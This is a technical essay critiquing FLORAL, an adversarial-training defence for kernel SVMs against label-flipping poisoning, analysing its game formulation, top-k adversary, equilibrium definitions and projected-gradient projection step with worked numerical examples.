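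The zero-sum adversary's objective still differs from a real attacker's, but for a different reason. The adversary measures the current classifier against altered labels, whereas a real attacker cares about how the retrained classifier performs on the true labels. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, object to zero-sum poisoning attacks because an attack can raise the training loss without much changing predictions on test data. As far as I can tell, the same criticism applies to FLORAL.

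FLORAL borrows from Robey and colleagues the idea of giving the learner and the adversary separate objectives, but it lacks the guarantee that motivated the idea. Its adversary maximises a sum of dual variables, which is neither the test error nor a lower bound on it.

### Does the worst case protect the wrong points?

Bal and colleagues also argue that the zero-sum version would guard only against flips far from the boundary. They consider such flips easy to detect and not very harmful, because soft-margin SVMs tolerate outliers. They think flips on support vectors do more damage.

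The learner minimises the largest loss over all sets of up to $k$ flips, so its loss under any one of those sets, including flips on support vectors, can't be larger than that. If the real attacker changed at most $k$ labels, one of those sets flips them back and recovers the true labels. The learner's hinge loss on the true labels is therefore at most the worst-case loss. Each wrong prediction has a hinge loss of at least 1, so this also bounds the number of training points the learner misclassifies.

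This bound is often too loose to be useful. In the four-point example with one flip, the worst-case loss is 3, so the bound allows three errors, though the classifier makes none. The bound is at least $k$ whenever the classifier agrees with at least $k$ of the received labels. It also covers only the training points. FLORAL doesn't provide even this bound, because its adversary doesn't look for the largest loss.

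Whether distant flips are harmless depends on the kernel. They seriously damaged linear SVMs in both the four-point example and Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's experiments, but in those experiments they did much less damage to SVMs with RBF kernels. *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties* (2025) also notes that convex losses such as the hinge do worse than the 0–1 loss when the data contain outliers or flipped labels. Bal and colleagues' case is therefore stronger for the RBF kernels they use than for SVMs in general.

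### Is the search combinatorial?

The zero-sum adversary can find its best response, meaning the best set of flips within the budget, by sorting the points. An attacker who must predict the retrained classifier would instead have to search a vast number of combinations. FLORAL's adversary also ranks points, but by a different score, so the amount of computation is no reason to prefer it or the zero-sum adversary.

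The remaining case for FLORAL is narrower. Worst-case hinge loss may be a poor guide to which labels matter, and dual variables might be a better one, but this is largely an empirical question.

### What the labels do to the dual

FLORAL works with the dual problem, where it is easy to get the direction of the contest wrong. For fixed labels $\tilde y$, the smallest training loss that the learner can reach equals the largest value of the dual:

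$$\min_{w,b}\; V(f,\tilde y) \;=\; \max_{\lambda}\;\Bigl(\sum_i\lambda_i - \frac{1}{2}\lambda^\top \tilde Q\lambda\Bigr) \quad\text{subject to } \tilde y^\top\lambda = 0,\; 0\le\lambda_i\le C,$$

where $V$ is the SVM objective from before and $\tilde Q_{ij} = \tilde y_i\tilde y_j K_{ij}$. Reversing the sign gives the usual minimisation, with the objective $D(\lambda, \tilde y) = \frac{1}{2}\lambda^\top\tilde Q\lambda - \sum_i \lambda_i$.

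Suppose an attacker flips labels to raise the loss of the retrained SVM. The attacker maximises over $\tilde y$, and the dual already maximises over $\lambda$, so together they form one joint maximisation. Equivalently, both minimise $D$. In the four-point example, flipping the label at 2 raises the retrained loss from $\frac12$ to 2 and lowers $D$ from $-\frac12$ to $-2$. "Min-max over the dual" therefore describes this contest only loosely. The two sides visibly oppose each other in the primal, where the learner chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise the loss.

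An adversary that maximised $D$ would choose labels that make the data easier to fit. *A Mathematical Programming approach to Binary Supervised Classification with Label Noise* (Blanco, Japón and Puerto, 2020) proposes a similar method for cleaning up noisy data, in which the learner can relabel training points itself, at a fixed penalty per point, whenever this reduces its loss by enough. For a fixed classifier, it relabels the points with the most negative $m_i$, at the opposite end of the ranking from those the zero-sum adversary chooses. This optimistic version is also mathematically harder, because a minimum of convex functions generally isn't convex, so it does need yes-or-no variables.

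An attack can also be harmful without raising the retrained loss. If an attacker flips all four labels in the example, the retrained SVM has a training loss of $\frac12$, the same as on clean data, but misclassifies all four points according to their true labels. This is why alfa looks for flips that the retrained classifier fits well.

### FLORAL's two-level problem

FLORAL separates the two objectives. The learner solves the SVM dual on the altered labels,

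$$\min_{\lambda}\;\frac{1}{2}\lambda^\top\tilde Q\lambda - \sum_i\lambda_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde y(\lambda)^\top\lambda = 0,\quad 0\le\lambda_i\le C,$$

with $\tilde Q_{ij} = \tilde y_i(\lambda)\,\tilde y_j(\lambda)\,K_{ij}$. The altered labels $\tilde y(\lambda)$ are the $y'$ part of a solution to the adversary's problem:

$$\max_{y'\in\{-1,+1\}^n,\;u\in\{0,1\}^n}\;\lambda^\top u \quad\text{subject to}\quad y'_i = y_i(1-2u_i),\quad \sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i\neq y'_i\} = k.$$

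The variable $u_i$ is 1 if the adversary flips label $i$ and 0 otherwise. The objective $\lambda^\top u$ is the sum of the flipped points' dual variables, so the solution is to flip the $k$ points with the largest $\lambda_i$. The algorithm randomises this choice among the top $B$ points, but $B$ doesn't appear in the formulation. The adversary always starts from the received labels $y$, so flips don't accumulate from one choice of $\lambda$ to the next.

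The loss, the labels and the kernel do not appear in the adversary's objective and affect the adversary's choice only through $\lambda$. In the clean four-point example, this adversary flips the label of an inner point, while the zero-sum adversary flips the label of an outer point.

Changing the objective makes the full problem discontinuous and generally nonconvex as a function of $\lambda$ alone, unlike the zero-sum version. The learner's problem is convex for fixed labels, but $\tilde y(\lambda)$ jumps whenever two points swap places in the ranking around position $k$, and the matrix $\tilde Q$ and the equality constraint jump with it.

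### Who moves first

Bal and colleagues describe this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to an action and a follower then responds. Their learner leads by revealing $\lambda$, and the simulated adversary follows by flipping labels. In real poisoning the attacker moves first, so Lu and colleagues make the attacker the leader in their main formulation. They consider both orders realistic, depending on how aware the defender is of poisoning, and report that the order significantly affects the results.

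In a zero-sum game, letting the learner go first is at least cautious. The follower sees the leader's move, so the learner's loss is never lower when it leads than when the attacker leads. In the four-point example with one flip, a learner that leads can keep its objective down to 3.125. If the attacker leads, the most damaging flip leaves the retrained SVM with an objective of only 2. The gap closes if the leading attacker can toss a coin to decide which outer label to flip and the learner must minimise its expected loss without seeing the result.

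No such inequality applies to FLORAL, because its simulated adversary doesn't maximise the learner's loss. It chooses flips without predicting how the learner will respond, whereas a real attacker running alfa does predict the response. Training against the simulated adversary therefore doesn't necessarily prepare the learner for the real attacker.

### A Stackelberg name for a Nash condition

Lu and colleagues state the standard definition of a Stackelberg equilibrium. The follower has a best response to every action of the leader, and the leader chooses the action that gives it the best outcome after the follower's best response. A Nash equilibrium requires less of the leader, because each player's action only has to be a best response to the other's fixed action.

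The definition that Bal and colleagues use in their convergence analysis is a pair $(\hat\lambda, \hat y)$ that satisfies two conditions:

- $\hat y$ is the adversary's response to $\hat\lambda$.
- A projected gradient step on the labels $\hat y$ leaves $\hat\lambda$ where it is.

For a convex problem, the second condition holds exactly when $\hat\lambda$ is optimal for $\hat y$. It does not compare $\hat\lambda$ with choices that would have led the adversary to flip different labels. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium, specifically a generalised one, because the labels also determine which $\lambda$ the learner may choose.

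The four-point example shows the difference if the point at $-2$ moves to $-1.5$, with $C = 1$ and the linear kernel unchanged and one flip allowed. If the adversary flips the label at 1, the optimal dual variables are $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. The point at 1 ties for the largest dual variable, so flipping it is a best response and the pair meets the definition. Flipping the label at $-1$ also gives an equilibrium, with dual variables $(1, 1, 0, 0)$. But $D$ is $-1.5$ in the first case and $-1.875$ in the second. A leader minimising $D$ would commit to the second, so the first is an equilibrium under the definition but not the leader's best commitment.

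The leader's preference is also odd, because the reversed sign gives the lower $D$ to the labels with the higher training loss (1.875 against 1.5). A learner that fully exploited its position as leader would favour dual variables that provoke flips it fits badly, which is not the aim of a defence. The weaker Nash condition is arguably a more sensible target, since it requires only that the SVM be properly trained on the labels that its own dual variables provoke.

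Near an equilibrium, the two ideas largely agree. If the $k$-th largest dual variable is strictly larger than the next one, a small change in $\lambda$ does not change the flips. Since $\hat\lambda$ is already optimal for those labels, it is the leader's best commitment among nearby choices, though a distant one may be better.

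## The adversary's step: flipping the labels with the largest dual variables

In each round, FLORAL's simulated adversary takes the $B$ training points with the largest current dual variables as candidates, then picks $k$ of them at random and flips their labels. Bal and colleagues call this rule randomised top-k. The learner then takes one gradient step using the altered labels. The flips don't carry over to the next round.

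In the published algorithm, $k$ is supposed to be much smaller than $B$, but the experiments use $B = 2k$, so the adversary flips half of the candidates. On Moon, a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents with 500 training points, $k$ ranges from 5 to 125. At $k = 125$, the 250 candidates make up half the training set.

Bal and colleagues randomise which labels are flipped, partly to keep the algorithm from settling in a poor local solution. A deterministic adversary would flip the same $k$ labels in every round until the ranking changed, and the learner would gradually fit that one altered dataset. Choosing even 5 labels at random from 10 candidates gives 252 possible sets of flips.

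Training starts with every dual variable at zero, which leaves nothing to rank, so Bal and colleagues add one warm-up round. The first gradient step raises all dual variables equally, and enforcing the constraint $y^\top\lambda = 0$ then shifts each class by a constant so that the two classes have the same total weight. All points within a class still tie, and those in the smaller class have the larger value. The first candidates are therefore arbitrary members of the smaller class, and the ranking becomes informative only as later steps give points in the same class different values.

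### What a dual variable measures

The classifier's score is $f(x) = \sum_j \lambda_j y_j k(x, x_j) + b$. If the adversary flips label $i$ while $b$ and all the dual variables stay fixed, only one term changes sign, and the score at $x$ changes by

$$-2\lambda_i y_i k(x_i, x).$$

The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes representer methods, which use the same decomposition to explain predictions. They write a prediction as a sum over the training points, where each point contributes its coefficient times its kernel similarity to the test input. Flipping a point's label reverses the sign of its contribution, which explains the factor of two.

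With the RBF kernel, $k(x_i, x)$ is at most 1 and reaches 1 at $x = x_i$. Flipping the label of $x_i$ therefore changes the score by at most $2\lambda_i$, and ranking points by $\lambda_i$ ranks them by this maximum change. With a linear kernel, $k(x_i, x)$ also grows with the length of $x_i$, so ranking by $\lambda_i$ alone would place long vectors too low. So the rule suits the RBF kernel that FLORAL's experiments use.

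The dual variable also affects how much a flip changes the learner's gradient. Component $p$ of the dual's gradient is $\sum_j \tilde Q_{pj}\lambda_j - 1$. For a point $p$ that keeps its label, flipping label $i$ changes this component by $-2\lambda_i Q_{pi}$. If $\lambda_i = 0$, the flip has no effect on any other point's next gradient step.

Flipping several labels at once changes the weight vector $w$ by $-2\sum_i \lambda_i y_i \phi(x_i)$, where the sum runs over the flipped points. With the RBF kernel each $\phi(x_i)$ has length 1, so the change has length at most $2\sum_i\lambda_i$. FLORAL's adversary maximises this upper bound when it takes the top $k$ without randomising. If the flipped points lie near each other, their contributions add up to nearly the bound when the labels are the same, but mostly cancel when the labels are opposite. A ranking of individual points can't take this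 into account, whereas the cluster attack of Xiao and colleagues can.

### What the ranking leaves out

The analysis above keeps $\lambda$ fixed, and retraining can reverse which flip does more damage. In the clean four-point example, $\lambda = (0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$ and $f(x) = x$. With $\lambda$ fixed, flipping the label at 1 makes the score zero everywhere, while flipping the label at 2 changes nothing. After retraining, flipping the label at 2 does more damage (50% error, against 25% for the label at 1).

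To see why, let $\lambda_i'$ be the flipped point's dual variable after retraining. Its contribution to the score changes by $-(\lambda_i + \lambda_i')\,y_i k(x_i, x)$. Keeping $\lambda$ fixed amounts to assuming $\lambda_i' = \lambda_i$. But a point that the classifier used to get right comfortably may well violate the margin once its label is wrong, and then $\lambda_i' = C$. If this happened to every flipped point, $\lambda_i + \lambda_i'$ would lie between $C$ and $2C$, and a point with a dual variable of zero would have at least half the effect of any other point at the same distance from $x$. This comparison is rough because the other dual variables also adjust, but it explains how alfa-tilt can do so much damage by flipping points whose dual variables are zero.

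Bal and colleagues compare their rule to influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training point counted slightly more or less. *RelatIF* (2020) shows that in a soft-margin SVM, every point that isn't a support vector has an influence of exactly zero. Removing such a point does leave the model unchanged, but relabelling it can change the model, so the dual variable is a poorer guide to the effect of relabelling. Bal and colleagues note that label poisoning can move the boundary by flipping points far from it as well as points near it, and an adversary that considers only large dual variables may miss some of the distant ones.

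Inside the training loop, however, keeping $\lambda$ fixed is a good approximation. The learner takes only one small step before the adversary restores the labels and draws new flips, so a flipped point's dual variable has little time to grow. The real attacker's flips stay in place throughout training. The ranking therefore describes the simulated adversary's power within a round much better than the real attacker's.

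The ranking also does not depend on where the test points lie. *RelatIF* calculates that the influence of a support vector on a test point is proportional to $y_i y_{\text{test}} k(x_i, x_{\text{test}})$, so the most influential support vectors are those most similar to the test point. A point with a large dual variable may affect no test prediction if it lies far from the test points, yet it ranks above a point in the middle of the test data whose dual variable is slightly smaller.

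The extreme case is the one in which $C$ is so small that all dual variables tie. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, consider an SVM without the constant $b$ and prove that if

$$\max_i \sum_j |K_{ij}| \le \frac{1}{C},$$

then every dual variable equals $C$, whatever the labels are. Retraining then has no effect on $\lambda$, so the formula $-2\lambda_i y_i k(x_i, x)$ is exact, yet the ranking is useless. To change the prediction at a test point $t$ with as few flips as possible, an attacker sorts the training points by how much $y_i k(x_i, t)$ supports the current prediction and flips from the top. The best choice depends entirely on the kernel factor that FLORAL's rule leaves out. With the RBF kernel, no row sum exceeds $n$, so any $C$ up to $1/n$ is small enough. For 500 points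 that is 0.002, far below the values of 10 and 100 that Bal and colleagues use on Moon.

Partial ties are a more realistic concern. If a fully trained SVM has more than $B$ margin violators, their dual variables all equal $C$, so the top $B$ is an arbitrary choice among them. The convergence theorem assumes that there are no ties. But the Moon runs probably stop well before this happens. The step size there starts at no more than 0.0007 and shrinks by a factor of ten every 100 or 200 rounds, so the learner's 500 steps add up to at most about 0.155. A point whose gradient component stays at $-1$ would end with a dual variable near 0.15, and one at $-3$ with about 0.45. Reaching a cap of 10 would take an average gradient of about $-65$.

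### The average of many random flips

The steps are so small that $\lambda$ barely changes over twenty rounds, while the adversary draws a new set of flips each round. The learner therefore responds mostly to the average of these sets. To calculate this average, let $s_i$ be $-1$ if the adversary flips label $i$ and $1$ otherwise, so that $\tilde Q_{ij} = s_i s_j Q_{ij}$.

Start with the simpler case in which every label flips independently with probability $p$. Each $s_i$ then averages $1 - 2p$, and for two different points the product $s_i s_j$ averages $(1-2p)^2$. The diagonal doesn't change, since $s_i^2 = 1$. The average matrix is

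$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde Q] = (1-2p)^2\, Q + 4p(1-p)\,\mathrm{diag}(K_{11}, \dots, K_{nn}).$$

This is the correction behind LN-SVM (label-noise SVM), the defence that Biggio and colleagues proposed in 2011. The learner picks a noise rate, replaces $Q$ by the average matrix and solves the SVM dual once, with no adversary or sampling. The off-diagonal entries shrink to 81% of their value at a noise rate of 5%, and to a quarter at 25%. The diagonal term adds a penalty of $2p(1-p)\sum_i K_{ii}\lambda_i^2$ to the objective. Because the dual variables are squared, one large variable generally adds more to the penalty than several small ones with the same sum, so the solution tends to spread its weight over more points and rely less on any single label.

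FLORAL's flips are neither independent nor spread over all the points. With $B = 2k$ the adversary flips exactly half of the candidates, so the average $s_i$ of a candidate is zero. For two different candidates, the product averages slightly below zero, because one flip makes another a little less likely. The $s_i$ of all candidates sum to zero in every draw, so $\sum_{i \ne j} s_i s_j = -B$, and dividing by the $B(B-1)$ ordered pairs gives $-1/(B-1)$. For a fixed $\lambda$, the average matrix has the entries

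$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde Q_{ij}] = \begin{cases} K_{ii} & \text{if } i = j,\\ Q_{ij} & \text{if } i \neq j \text{ and neither point is a candidate},\\ 0 & \text{if exactly one of them is},\\ -\dfrac{1}{B-1}\,Q_{ij} & \text{if } i \neq j \text{ and both are candidates}. \end{cases}$$

This correction is much stronger than LN-SVM's but applies to fewer points. It also depends on the choice $B = 2k$. If the adversary flipped only a tenth of the candidates, which is closer to what the published algorithm specifies, entries between candidates and other points would keep 80% of their value on average.

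The average gradient for a candidate $i$ is

$$K_{ii}\lambda_i - 1 - \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j} Q_{ij}\lambda_j,$$

where $j$ runs over the other candidates. The last term is an average of terms that can have either sign, so it is usually modest if the candidates have mixed labels and don't all lie close together. Without it, the gradient is zero at $\lambda_i = 1/K_{ii}$, and the learner's steps pull the dual variable towards that value. For the RBF kernel it is 1. When $C$ is 10 or 100, a dual variable above 1 would therefore shrink, which limits the influence of the strongest points. This is one possible explanation for the smoother boundaries that Bal and colleagues plot for FLORAL on Moon.

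But the pull works in both directions. If the dual variables on Moon stay below 1, as the step sizes suggest, it increases the candidates' weights. The smoothing then more plausibly comes from the effect on the other points. On average, the candidates contribute nothing to the other points' gradients, so those points have to reach the margin without help from the most influential ones. They gain weight until they do, and the classifier ends up relying on more of the data.

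The four-point example shows this with $k = 1$ and $B = 2$, which make the two inner points the candidates. At the clean optimum the ordinary gradient is $(1, 0, 0, 1)$, which keeps the outer points' dual variables at zero. If the adversary flips either inner label, the two inner contributions cancel and the gradient becomes $(-1, -1, -1, -1)$, so the next step raises all four dual variables.

Training neural networks on deliberately wrong labels can have a similar effect. In *DisturbLabel*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2016) replaced some labels at random with wrong ones in every training iteration of an image classifier and found that this reduced overfitting. They interpret the method as implicitly averaging over a huge number of networks trained on different label sets. It chooses which labels to replace at random from all the data, whereas FLORAL concentrates on points with large dual variables.

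This averaging argument is only a heuristic, because the learner also projects $\lambda$ after each gradient step, and the projection depends on the flipped labels too. In the four-point example, the projection matters more than the gradient. If the adversary flips the label at $-1$, the old $\lambda$ violates the new constraint $\tilde y^\top\lambda = 0$, and even with a negligible step size the projection moves it from $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$ to $(\tfrac13, \tfrac16, \tfrac16, 0)$. Flipping the label at $1$ gives the mirror image. Averaged over the two flips, every point has a weight of $\tfrac16$, so the projection also evens out the weights here, but this isn't guaranteed in general. The average matrix also changes whenever points enter or leave the top $B$.

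### Restoring poisoned labels

Bal and colleagues describe an implicit sanitisation in which a simulated flip restores a poisoned label, but the repair lasts only one round. With $B = 2k$, a poisoned candidate has its true label in half the rounds and its false label in the other half. FLORAL therefore reduces the label's influence more than it corrects the label, and it reduces the influence of a clean candidate's label in the same way. The learner benefits if poisoned points are more common among the candidates than in the rest of the data.

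There is some reason to expect this early in training. If we ignore the projection, each step raises $\lambda_i$ in proportion to $1 - \sum_j \tilde Q_{ij}\lambda_j$. The sum is positive if the point's label agrees with its neighbours' labels and negative if it disagrees. The dual variable of a point with an isolated wrong label therefore grows faster than that of a correctly labelled point nearby, and should soon enter the top $B$. Since the runs on Moon probably stop before many dual variables reach $C$, the ranking may still reflect this difference at the end.

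A group of wrong labels is harder to catch when the mislabelled points are close together, because each has neighbours with the same wrong label. This happens in the poisoned versions of Moon, which Bal and colleagues created by flipping the labels of the points farthest from a linear boundary. These points tend to lie together at the outer edges of the crescents. Flipped points next to correctly labelled ones should gain weight quickly, but those surrounded by other flipped points look like ordinary members of the wrong class.

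Bal and colleagues measured the effect on versions of Moon with 5%, 10% and 25% of the labels poisoned, and report that FLORAL recovers 25–35% of the poisoned labels on average. They describe this as the rate at which FLORAL disrupts the initial attack, but give no formula for it. It most naturally means the share of poisoned labels that the adversary restores in a typical round. An adversary that chose $k$ of the $n$ points at random would also restore each poisoned label with probability $k/n$, which on Moon is 1% for $k = 5$ and 25% for $k = 125$. A recovery rate of 30% would therefore be far above chance for $k = 5$ but only slightly above it for $k = 125$.

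The flips that don't hit poisoned labels corrupt clean ones. Suppose the adversary restores 30% of the poisoned labels in a round. The learner then trains on the following number of wrong labels out of 500:

| Wrong labels received | $k = 10$ (chance 2%) | $k = 25$ (chance 5%) | $k = 50$ (chance 10%) | $k = 125$ (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 35 | 60 | 135 |
| 50 | impossible | 45 | 70 | 145 |
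| 125 | impossible | impossible | 100 | 175 |

In the impossible cases, 30% of the poisoned labels is more than $k$. A round reduces the number of wrong labels only if more than half of its flips hit poisoned points. With 125 poisoned labels, a 30% recovery rate would mean about 38 repairs. The remaining flips would be new errors, about 12 with $k = 50$ and 87 with $k = 125$. The number of wrong labels doesn't directly measure harm, because new errors change from round to round and may be easier for the learner to average out than a fixed attack. Still, a recovery rate of 25–35% doesn't show that the learner trains on cleaner labels than it received.

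The recovery rate could instead count every poisoned label that the adversary restores at least once during training. Even with $k = 5$, random flips would reach about 99% of the points at least once over 500 rounds. A rate of 25–35% would then be far below chance and would mean that the adversary keeps flipping the same labels and never flips most of the poisoned ones.

Clean data has no wrong labels to repair, so every simulated flip introduces an error. Bal and colleagues find that smaller budgets work better on the clean version of Moon, while larger ones work better as the share of poisoned labels rises. Someone who doesn't know whether the labels are poisoned therefore has no obvious way to choose $k$.

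## The learner's step: a gradient step and a projection

After the simulated adversary flips labels, the learner takes one step of projected gradient descent on the SVM dual. It first moves the dual variables against the gradient, which usually violates the constraints. It then replaces the result with the nearest point that satisfies them. The projection matters more here than in ordinary SVM training because each new set of flips changes the constraint $\tilde y^\top\lambda = 0$.

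### The whole loop

1. Compute the Gram matrix $K$ and set every dual variable to zero.
2. Warm up with one projected gradient step on the received labels $y$, without any flips.
3. Take the $B$ points with the largest dual variables, choose $k$ of them at random and flip their received labels. Call the resulting labels $\tilde y$.
4. Compute the gradient $g = \tilde Q\lambda - \mathbf{1}$, where $\tilde Q_{ij} = \tilde y_i\tilde y_j K_{ij}$ and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones.
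5. Take a gradient step to $z = \lambda - \eta g$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
6. Replace $\lambda$ with the point nearest to $z$ that satisfies $\tilde y^\top\lambda = 0$ and $0 \le \lambda_i \le C$.
7. Return to step 3, starting again from the received labels. After $T$ rounds, output the classifier with the final $\lambda$.

Bal and colleagues mention step 2 among their experimental details but leave it out of the published pseudocode. If there are $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative labels, this step gives each positive point a weight of $2\eta n_-/n$ and each negative point $2\eta n_+/n$.

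The loop runs for $T = 500$ rounds on Moon and $T = 1{,}000$ on IMDB, a dataset of film reviews. Without step 3, it is ordinary SVM training by projected gradient descent, which Bal and colleagues use to train the SVMs they compare with FLORAL.

### The gradient

For fixed labels, the dual objective is

$$D(\lambda, \tilde y) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\lambda_j\,\tilde y_i\tilde y_j K_{ij} - \sum_i\lambda_i.$$

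The variable $\lambda_p$ appears in row $p$ and column $p$ of the double sum. Since $K$ is symmetric, the two contribute equally and cancel the factor of one half:

$$g_p = \frac{\partial D}{\partial\lambda_p} = \tilde y_p\sum_j \tilde y_j\lambda_j K_{pj} - 1.$$

The sum is the classifier's score at $x_p$ without the constant $b$. The gradient step therefore raises $\lambda_p$ when the product of this score and the altered label is below 1, and lowers $\lambda_p$ when the product is above 1. The projection accounts for the effect of $b$.

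This formula treats the labels as constants, even though $\lambda$ determines which points the adversary can flip. Differentiating through the adversary's choice wouldn't help, because small changes in $\lambda$ usually leave the candidates unchanged.

Flipping labels doesn't change the eigenvalues of $\tilde Q$, which are those of $K$, so the same step size can suit every round. For fixed labels, a projected gradient step can't increase the objective if $\eta$ is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $K$. With the RBF kernel, that eigenvalue is at most $n$. On Moon, where $n = 500$, any step size below 0.004 therefore meets this condition, including all those that Bal and colleagues use. On IMDB, with 20,000 training points, only step sizes below 0.0001 are guaranteed to meet it. Larger ones may still do so if the reviews aren't too similar to one another under the kernel.

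### The projection

The learner now needs the solution of

$$\min_\lambda\;\frac{1}{2}\|\lambda - z\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde y^\top\lambda = 0,\quad 0\le\lambda_i\le C.$$

Attach a multiplier $\mu$ to the equality constraint and keep the limits on $\lambda_i$ as they are. The Lagrangian is then a sum of separate terms, one per point:

$$\sum_i\Bigl(\frac{1}{2}(\lambda_i - z_i)^2 + \mu\tilde y_i\lambda_i\Bigr).$$

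Without limits, each term is smallest at $\lambda_i = z_i - \mu\tilde y_i$. Each term is a parabola, so if this value lies outside the interval from 0 to $C$, the best allowed value is the nearer end. The projection is therefore

$$\lambda_i = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,C]}(z_i - \mu\tilde y_i), \qquad\text{with } \mu \text{ chosen so that } \tilde y^\top\lambda = 0.$$

A positive $\mu$ subtracts the same amount from the value at every point labelled $+1$ and adds it to the value at every point labelled $-1$, except where a value reaches its limit. This reduces a problem in $n$ variables to a search for the single number $\mu$.

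The number $\mu$ is closely related to the SVM's constant $b$. Suppose the labels stay fixed and $\lambda$ has stopped moving. For a point with a dual variable strictly between 0 and $C$, the gradient step and the shift by $\mu$ must cancel, so $\eta g_i = -\mu\tilde y_i$. Such a point is also on the margin, where $\tilde y_i f(x_i) = 1$ and hence $g_i = -\tilde y_i b$, so $\mu = \eta b$. While the labels are still changing, the shift by $\mu$ must also restore the constraint, and $\mu/\eta$ can be far from any sensible value of $b$.

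### Finding μ with Newton's method

Write the amount by which the constraint fails as

$$r(\mu) = \sum_i \tilde y_i\,\mathrm{clip}_{[0,C]}(z_i - \mu\tilde y_i).$$

Each point strictly between its limits contributes a slope of $-\tilde y_i^2 = -1$, and every other point contributes zero. So $r$ is continuous, never increases, and consists of straight pieces with slope $-m$, where $m$ is the number of points between their limits. Newton's method follows the current piece to where it would cross zero:

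$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + \frac{r(\mu)}{m} = \frac{1}{m}\Bigl(\sum_{i\,\text{at}\,C} C\tilde y_i + \sum_{i\,\text{between}} \tilde y_i z_i\Bigr).$$

Bal and colleagues use the right-hand side as the update in what they call a fixed-point iteration. They start at $\mu = 0$, classify the points by their values after clipping, update $\mu$ and repeat. They describe this as approximating the projection, but once the iteration has correctly identified which points are at their limits, the next update gives the exact $\mu$ for the projection, apart from rounding error.

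Here is one complete round for the four points at $-2$, $-1$, $1$ and $2$, again with the linear kernel and $C = 1$, and with step size $\eta = 0.1$. The current dual variables are $\lambda = (0.2, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3)$, which satisfy the constraint for the received labels. The adversary flips the second label, so $\tilde y = (-,+,+,+)$.

With a linear kernel, the learner can compute $w = \sum_j\tilde y_j\lambda_j x_j$ first. It is $0.4 - 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.9$, down from 2.1 before the flip. The gradient components are $\tilde y_p x_p w - 1$, which gives

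$$g = (0.8,\,-1.9,\,-0.1,\,0.8), \qquad z = (0.12,\,0.79,\,0.51,\,0.22).$$

At $\mu = 0$ all four values are between 0 and 1, and $r(0) = -0.12 + 0.79 + 0.51 + 0.22 = 1.4$. The first update is $\mu = 1.4/4 = 0.35$. This would make the last dual variable $-0.13$, so clipping sets it to zero and leaves $(0.47, 0.44, 0.16, 0)$, with a remaining error of 0.13. Three points are now between their limits, so the second update adds $0.13/3$ and gives $\mu \approx 0.393$. The new dual variables are about

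$$\lambda = (0.513,\,0.397,\,0.117,\,0),$$

and they satisfy the constraint.

The sum in the update must use the unprojected values $z_i$. The pseudocode instead has the symbol for the clipped values from the current pass, which drops the previous $\mu$ from the update. This looks like a slip in notation, since the derivation in the appendix has $z_i$. In the worked round, implementing the pseudocode as printed takes $\mu$ from 0.35 to 0.043, and it eventually alternates between two values no larger than 0.22.

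### When Newton's method can fail

Newton's method can't cycle if every $z_i$ starts strictly between 0 and $C$, as in the worked round. Suppose $r(0)$ is positive, so $\mu$ has to rise. As it does, positive points move down until they reach 0, negative points move up until they reach $C$, and both then stay there. The slope can therefore only get flatter, so each update stops short of the solution or lands on it. The same argument works in reverse if $r(0)$ is negative.

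If some $z_i$ are outside their limits, points can move within their limits as $\mu$ changes, and Newton's method may overshoot. Suppose $C = 1$, the labels are $(+,+,-,-)$ and $z = (1.2,\,0.4,\,-0.2,\,-1)$. At $\mu = 0$ the clipped values are $(1, 0.4, 0, 0)$. Only one point is strictly between its limits, so the next iterate is $\mu = 1.4$. At $\mu = 1.4$ the clipped values are $(0, 0, 1, 0.4)$, and the next update returns to $\mu = 0$. The iteration keeps alternating between these two values and never reaches the solution, which is halfway between them at $\mu = 0.7$, with $\lambda = (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0)$. FLORAL's small step sizes keep $z$ close to its limits, so such cycles should be rare in practice.

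The formula also fails when every point is at a limit, because then $m = 0$. Bal and colleagues replace $m$ by 1 in that case. Secchin and Silva (2026), in *Parallel Newton methods for the continuous quadratic knapsack problem*, move $\mu$ to the nearest value at which the slope changes. Their algorithm also keeps an interval that must contain the solution. If a Newton update would leave this interval, the algorithm draws a straight line between the function's values at the two ends and moves to where that line crosses zero. In the cycling example, this finds $\mu = 0.7$ immediately.

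Bisection is simpler and can't cycle. It starts with one value of $\mu$ for which $r$ is positive and one for which it is negative, evaluates $r$ at the midpoint, and keeps the half in which the sign changes. Forty halvings shrink the interval by a factor of about $10^{12}$. *Active Set Algorithm for Large-Scale Continuous Knapsack Problems* (2010) notes that bisection works because $r$ is monotone, and speeds it up by adding quadratic interpolation.

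FLORAL's projection is a special case of the continuous quadratic knapsack problem, which minimises a sum of separate quadratic terms subject to limits on each variable and one linear equation. Fast solvers for this problem have existed for decades. Liu, Xie and Yang (2026), in *Dynamic-Threshold Algorithms for the Continuous Quadratic Knapsack Problem*, trace them back to a method that sorts the values at which the slope changes, in time proportional to $n\log n$, and to later searches that take time proportional to $n$. Cominetti, Mascarenhas and Silva (2014), in *A Newton’s method for the continuous quadratic knapsack problem*, give a worst case of order $n^2$ for their version of Newton's method, though in their experiments the total work grew about linearly.

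### New labels force a move without a gradient step

If $\eta = 0$ in the worked round, the gradient has no effect and $z$ is the old $\lambda = (0.2, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3)$. These values satisfied the constraint under the old labels, but flipping the second label makes $\tilde y^\top\lambda$ equal 1.2 instead of 0. The projection finds $\mu = 0.3$ and returns $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0)$. The point at $-2$ is now the only negative one, so its weight must equal the total weight of the positive points.

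Most of the change in the full round comes from the constraint. The projection alone moves $\lambda$ by a distance of 0.6, and including the gradient step shifts the end point by only about 0.13.

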